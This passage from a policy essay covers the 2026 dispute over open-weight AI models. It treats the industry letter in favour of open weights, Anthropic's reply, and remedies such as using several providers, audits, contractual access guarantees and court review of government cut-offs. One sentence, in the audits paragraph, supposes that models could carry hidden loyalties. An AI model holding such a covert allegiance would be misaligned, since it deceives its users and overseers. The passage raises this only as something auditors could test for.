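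Stimson is a think tank with no AI model to sell, but it published the essay in a series meant to challenge conventional thinking in foreign policy, a format that favors a strong case against the prevailing view. If anything, the essay's forecast was too cautious. It predicted an open model with Mythos's risky capabilities within a year, and GLM-5.3 came close in two months.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir and other companies made a similar case on 24 July in a letter published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 signatories that day, more than 50 firms soon joined, and the total passed 270 by 3 August. The companies argued that open weights widen access to AI, reduce costs and free customers from dependence on one provider. They admitted that developers cannot control a model after release, but said defenders need models as capable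 as those attackers use. They also warned that a few closed models would be "single points of failure".

Most of the signatories had something to gain. Nvidia sells chips to almost everybody who runs AI models, so it benefits if thousands of companies run their own. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run the models on, and Databricks and many smaller signatories sell software for using open models. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, although they mostly offer closed models. They may agree with the letter, but signing was also easy because it did not commit them to releasing their best weights.

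Anthropic did not sign. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics, including David Sacks, accused the company of using safety to protect its business. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on Anthropic's website that the company had never supported a ban on open-weight models. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals.

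Amodei's main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. He wrote that it would not matter whether that government published the weights, and that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army. He asked for tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also disputed the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, particularly in biology, where defence is slow.

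These measures would also help Anthropic. Restrictions on chips and distillation would hold back the Chinese companies that sell cheaper models, and Anthropic, with 55% of the API market, has a lot to lose to those companies. That interest does not make Amodei wrong. His proposed tests would apply to Anthropic's own products, and the company had called for similar measures before Kimi K3 appeared.

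The same test could still affect open and closed models very differently. The developer of a closed model that failed could add safeguards and release it, but the developer of an equally capable open-weight model might have to keep the weights private. Mandatory testing could therefore become an undeclared ban on the most capable open-weight models. Whether that would be justified depends on how strict the standard is, which Amodei leaves to the results of the tests. His proposal also requires other countries to participate, and he acknowledges that even China would have to take part.

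### Remedies short of open weights

Customers can protect themselves against one company's decisions by using several providers. A business that regularly tests its software with two models can switch in hours instead of weeks. Having several providers does not protect a foreign government if they are all American, because one order from Washington could stop them all. At least one should therefore be outside the United States. Closed developers could create more suppliers by selling distillation rights to American open-weight developers, as Hedlin suggests, though at first these suppliers would also be under the US government.

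Audits can examine power inside an AI company that users never see. Outside inspectors could check who can use the company's most capable models, what they use them for, and whether several people must approve sensitive work. They could also test the models for hidden loyalties, even if they could not prove that a model has none. Davidson and his co-authors recommend such audits, and also want several independent bodies to have access to the same AI capabilities. If courts and legislators could use AI as good as the president's, a president would find it harder to gain an advantage in secret.

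A provider could also guarantee access by contract. For instance, it could promise hospitals and public services a year's notice before retiring a model, and let a trustee keep a copy that a second company could run if the provider went bankrupt. As with key escrow, every extra copy gives thieves another target. A government order would also override the guarantee unless the law protected it or the trustee were in a country beyond that government's reach.

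Governments and companies sometimes have to act quickly, so due process cannot always come before a cut-off, but it can follow soon after. In June, Anthropic's customers waited 18 days for officials to change their minds. A law could require the government to tell the provider and its customers why it acted, limit the order to the dangerous function where possible, and defend it before a judge within three days. If the judge was not persuaded, the order would lapse.
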